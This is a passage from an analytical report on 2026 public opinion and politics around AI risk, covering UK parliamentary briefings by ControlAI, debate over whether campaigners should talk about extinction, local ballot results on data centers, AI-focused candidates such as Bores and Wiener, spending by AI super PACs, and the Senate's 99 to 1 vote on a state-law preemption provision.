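Signatures are public, so anyone can check them, unlike the honks and handshakes that campaigners report. They have led to some parliamentary business, including two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill. According to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), politicians in London increasingly thought by July 2026 that AI should count as a security threat. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members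 rather than the government very rarely become law.

García Martínez found that parliamentarians were more likely to engage with a topic when they could see that it mattered to their constituents, so she brought press articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had helped to run to the briefings. In that poll, 79% of people in the UK supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She would have needed a poll less if members had already been receiving many letters about AI. Later, more people used ControlAI's online tool to email their MPs, and she credits those emails with making the problem more salient in Parliament.

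American lawmakers may be equally willing to listen, but there is less evidence for this. PauseAI supporters met congressional staff around the group's 2026 conference. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes the meetings as hard to evaluate but apparently positive, with useful questions. The protest at the conference attracted little outside attention but strengthened bonds among participants.

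### Whether to say "extinction"

ControlAI's results fit the argument Nate Soares makes in his 2025 essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take a warning of extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious and sensible concern than if he seems embarrassed by it. Advocates who water down their message to seem respectable may therefore encourage the dismissal they fear.

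PauseAI's guide gives nearly the opposite advice, and so do Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that Americans rated messages about existential risk the least compelling. The settings may explain the difference. A volunteer on a sidewalk has a few seconds, while García Martínez had 45 minutes and could work up to the frightening part. When she said in her own name that AI could cause extinction, the natural response was to ask how, so she showed lawmakers the names of the scientists, including Nobel laureates, and chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement. Her results support being open about extinction, but they don't show that a stranger can do it without such a list.

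Soares draws mostly on his own conversations, and he spends his time among people willing to have them. At his Harvard talk with Kestin, most of the audience agreed with him before he spoke. PauseAI could test the two approaches in an afternoon by having volunteers alternate randomly between two opening lines and count how many people stop for each.

### What people were rejecting

People who turn a campaigner away may be rejecting the message that AI is dangerous, the campaigner, or the tactic used to get their attention. Campaigners tend to remember all three as dismissal, but only rejection of the message would support the claim that few people are worried.

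| Response | Where it happened | What it most likely rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Briefing, British parliamentary staffer | The message |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous system | Briefing, British parliamentarian | The message |
| The warnings are a marketing ploy | Skeptics in the press, Sept. 2026 | The messenger |
| Custom T-shirts suggest a fake grassroots movement | Legal Insurrection, Sept. 2026 | The messenger |
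| A hunger strike may do more harm than good | Comment to Trazzi, 2025 | The tactic |
| "I agree", but no flyer | Streets and campuses | The tactic, or nothing at all |

The staffer's remark about chicken recipes reflects a view that García Martínez says was relatively common. It was based on the AI the staffer had used, much like the answers of the people who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that AI was not a threat yet. Better AI might change that view, but it would not shake the faith in company boards. Some lawmakers accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could deal with it, since governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. One stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" If members of Parliament can feel this powerless, it is easier to see why Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, doesn't write letters.

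Many people think the warnings might be a marketing stunt, which Miller told Foot was "totally understandable". But this is a minority view in the United States, where Hashim and colleagues cite a September survey in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

People who share PauseAI's fears disagree most about tactics. Some worry that many people will first encounter the idea of extinction from AI through a handful of protesters with alarming signs, and will take it for a fringe belief. Others reply that every large protest movement was once small. PauseAI UK's history partly supports both views. A two-person protest outside an office in 2023 did not stop the movement from growing. But Miller describes fairly steady growth for three years and then a sudden rush in September 2026, which was set off by a resignation in San Francisco.

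## What voters did in elections and local ballots

Dozens of American towns and counties voted on local measures about data centers in 2026. Someone already filling in a ballot can vote on a measure in a few seconds, which takes far less time and nerve than marching against AI. Local votes are therefore a better way than protests to tell apathetic people from those who care but put other issues first. However, people have many reasons to dislike a data center besides concern about AI risk.

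### Forty of 41 contests

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 41 local contests on data centers on November 3. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40, as Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| What voters did | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
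| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezonings and other steps toward building at particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement for large developments | 1 | North Dakota |

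The first five rows cover the 27 restrictive measures that passed, and the next two cover the 13 favorable measures that failed. The last row covers Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the restrictive side lost.

Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 47 measures, and the restrictive side won 46 of them. At least three of the six extra measures were in Maine. Across all 47, the restrictive side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

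In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favored restricting data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn each of four rezonings by the city council, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The closest result was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where zoning passed with 53% of 627 ballots. Adopting it was the only way for residents to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant.

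Harwood's measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. About 75% of 430 voters rejected it. The ballot text did not mention data centers, so some voters may have been voting against red tape.

Neither acquiescence bias (a tendency to vote "yes") nor a tendency to vote "no" when unsure can explain these results. In Lundry's count, a "yes" vote meant allowing a data center in 13 contests, and the data center lost all 13. In the other contests, a "yes" vote meant restriction, and restriction won everywhere except Harwood.

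However, the places that voted were not typical. A measure often reaches the ballot because a developer wants to build nearby and enough residents sign a petition against it. Some voters also heard only one side. In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centers, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. Governing reports that the measure had no formal opposition because the developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign.

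National polls suggest that most other places would have voted the same way, though by smaller margins. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans, Lundry reports. NBC's exit poll also found 76% opposed. Before the election, Gallup found 71% opposed to an AI data center in their area, according to Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026).

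Much of this opposition was new. PBS reports that Annenberg's polling showed it rising from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer. Charles Franklin, who has run the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin for 15 years, told Pluribus News that no other opinion had changed so fast in that time. Opposition that formed this quickly could also fade quickly, for example if developers start paying for their own power plants.

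### What people have against data centers

None of the 41 contests was about whether companies should test their AI models or whether government should regulate them. The results are evidence of public opinion on AI only if people were voting partly against AI.

Much of the opposition to data centers depends on where they would be built. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An AI model can replace a worker in New Jersey wherever it was trained, so a person who objected only to AI would give the same answer to all three questions. The 25-point difference in opposition between the country and the town must come from local concerns.

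The ballots followed a similar pattern, with the restrictive side averaging 79% of the vote on specific projects and 51% on procedures, such as requiring a public vote on big developments.

The reasons people give are mostly local too. In August 2026, University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers, and 65% opposed having one in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents described environmental harm, such as strain on water supplies, and 15% described a worse quality of life, such as noise. The researchers describe the survey in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

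In TrueDot.ai's survey, more respondents worried about higher electricity bills than about harm from AI. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. Lundry argues that data centers are the one part of the rising cost of living that people can see and vote against, whereas they can't vote down grocery prices.

Others think data centers have come to represent broader worries. Mandela Barnes, a Democrat who ran for governor of Wisconsin, called them "some sort of physical manifestation of everything we have ever been worried about", according to Pluribus News. At the webinar that Mills covered, the pollster Brent Buchanan said that people in his focus groups described data centers as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Hearing that data centers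 also run GPS navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some participants, because those services already worked.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same webinar that people's objections about bills and water were not irrational, but that broader anxiety about AI affected how they saw data centers. That is plausible, since other large buildings, such as warehouses, rarely raise fears of surveillance. But new construction plans and higher bills better explain the sudden rise in opposition. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points within months in Annenberg's polling, while general concern about AI had barely changed in three years.

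A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking a random half of a sample about an AI data center and the other half about a factory that uses as much power, water and land. Any extra opposition to the data center would be a fair measure of how much of the opposition is due to AI.

For now, the votes are best read as local opposition that unease about AI has probably strengthened. They are weak evidence that people want AI models regulated, but better evidence against apathy, because residents gathered signatures and turned out to vote once the consequences of AI reached their own town. Some also want limits beyond their own town. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

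### Why candidate elections hide these preferences

A ballot measure puts one question to voters, while a candidate comes with positions on everything. Suppose that Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, compares two candidates as in Wlezien's model, with data centers in place of AI. With invented distances from what she wants:

| Issue | Weight | Distance from candidate A | Distance from candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
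| Cost of living | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Health care | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data centers | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Denise votes for candidate A, whose views are closer to hers overall, even though she agrees completely with candidate B about data centers. An analyst who saw only that vote might conclude that she had no objection to data centers. If the same ballot asked whether to allow one in her town, she would vote against it, however much or little the issue mattered to her compared with others.

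CBS News reports that most Republicans in its exit poll did not want a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Voters also can't express a preference on an issue when both candidates take the same side. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said that data centers should supply their own energy, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, promised to pause their development altogether. Shapiro's win doesn't show that Pennsylvanians wanted more data centers than Garrity did. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley", a Democrat, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Chuck Gray won a Republican primary in Wyoming after promising to "stop data centers".

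Some candidates took up data centers because voters kept raising the issue. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, had not planned to campaign on it, but developers proposed four data centers in his district after he entered the race. He won his primary, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether data centers decided any general election. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also grown more skeptical of them. But Democrats did well almost everywhere on election night, gaining a net 262 state legislative seats by Bonatesta's count two days later, so Brown and Hinojosa might both have won without mentioning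 data centers.

The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. CBS News reports that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. One would expect this even if the issue changed no votes, because Democrats were already more opposed to data centers.

Reason notes, however, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with less to gain from the issue. Another possible explanation is that the Democrats who needed an unusual issue were running in difficult districts.

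### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Two candidates for Congress were known for writing laws on AI itself. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He made regulating AI central to his campaign in the June 23, 2026, Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan.

Leading the Future, the political committee that wants light regulation of AI, spent about $8 million against him. The groups supporting him spent more than twice as much. City & State (2026) puts their total at around $18 million, including money from groups linked to Anthropic and from a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) puts it at $19 million.

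Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39.1%) and Bores 35,822 (35%), according to The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*.

The result is poor evidence that voters didn't care about AI. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same rules as Bores. He told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". A voter who wanted AI regulated could choose either man. Lasher was also backed by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor, while the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favorite.

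The result doesn't show that the AI industry's attacks work, either. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* calls the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, but the attacks also made Bores nationally known and brought him much of his outside support. He told supporters that he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

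California state senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047, which would have set safety rules for the most advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 Wiener won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat and city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

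Zhou and Gilman report in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (2026) that at least $18 million went to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan. Those totals cover money from every source, so they don't show how much the AI industry or its critics spent. The article's title gives three reasons for Wiener's victory, none of them AI. He had also led Chan by about 41% to 29% in the June primary, according to Legis1. At most, his win shows that a politician can try to regulate AI companies and still win an election in the city where many of them are based.

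One well-known author of AI legislation lost and the other won, and there is no good evidence that AI decided either race. A race would be more informative if one candidate wanted strict AI rules, the other wanted none, and they differed little otherwise.

### What the AI committees spent and won

Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, both operate through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

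| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |
| Primary results, summer 2026 | 25 of its 28 candidates had won, 1 had lost and 2 had yet to run | All its candidates had won except Bores |

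An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports the primary results. The groups' choice of candidates makes those results less impressive. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI committees mostly back incumbents, who nearly always win. Public First lost only the race in which it faced Leading the Future directly and spent most heavily.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in that race, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Sledge also found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. A simpler explanation may be that the committees wanted allies in Congress and so backed candidates who were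 sure to win.

Leading the Future announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left after the election. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Republicans were losing close races in general, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of the groups' money or of AI.

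### What the advertisements left out

The committees' advertisements suggest what their strategists thought would move voters. In early primaries in Texas, North Carolina, New York and Illinois, both networks largely left AI out of their ads and ran ads about immigration, Donald Trump and health care instead, according to *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news.

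Leading the Future may have kept quiet about AI either because its strategists thought voters had no interest in it, or because they thought voters disliked the industry and would punish any candidate it openly supported. Public First had no reason to fear such a backlash, since most Americans agree with it about regulation. If its strategists still preferred to talk about health care, they probably believed that AI would win fewer votes. This matches the polls in which few people name AI as their top issue.

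Kovacevich thinks the committees also meant the advertisements partly as a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against someone who wrote an AI law will understand the warning, even if the advertisements are about something else.

Candidates were more willing to talk about data centers. According to Brookings, a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts found that the posts went from mostly positive about data centers in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. Strategists disagreed about whether this helped. Reason reports that shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were doing poorly, and some candidates had begun to drop the subject.

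### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Legislators sometimes act on AI even when few voters are paying attention. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision attracted so little notice that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no if she had.

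Once the provision became known, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and children's online safety groups objected to it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, then abandoned the deal. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision.

The margin exaggerates how much senators wanted AI regulated. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, because by then the provision had no chance of surviving. Other senators may have cared more about states' rights than about AI. The vote also created no new rules for AI companies.

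But the vote shows that an issue can rank low with the public and still matter in Congress. Hardly any senator risked losing an election over the provision. The pressure came mainly from state officials and organized groups, who knew what they stood to lose, while no comparable group of voters was demanding that states stop regulating AI. The public's lack of attention had let the provision pass the House, but it also left the provision with almost no defenders once opponents noticed it.
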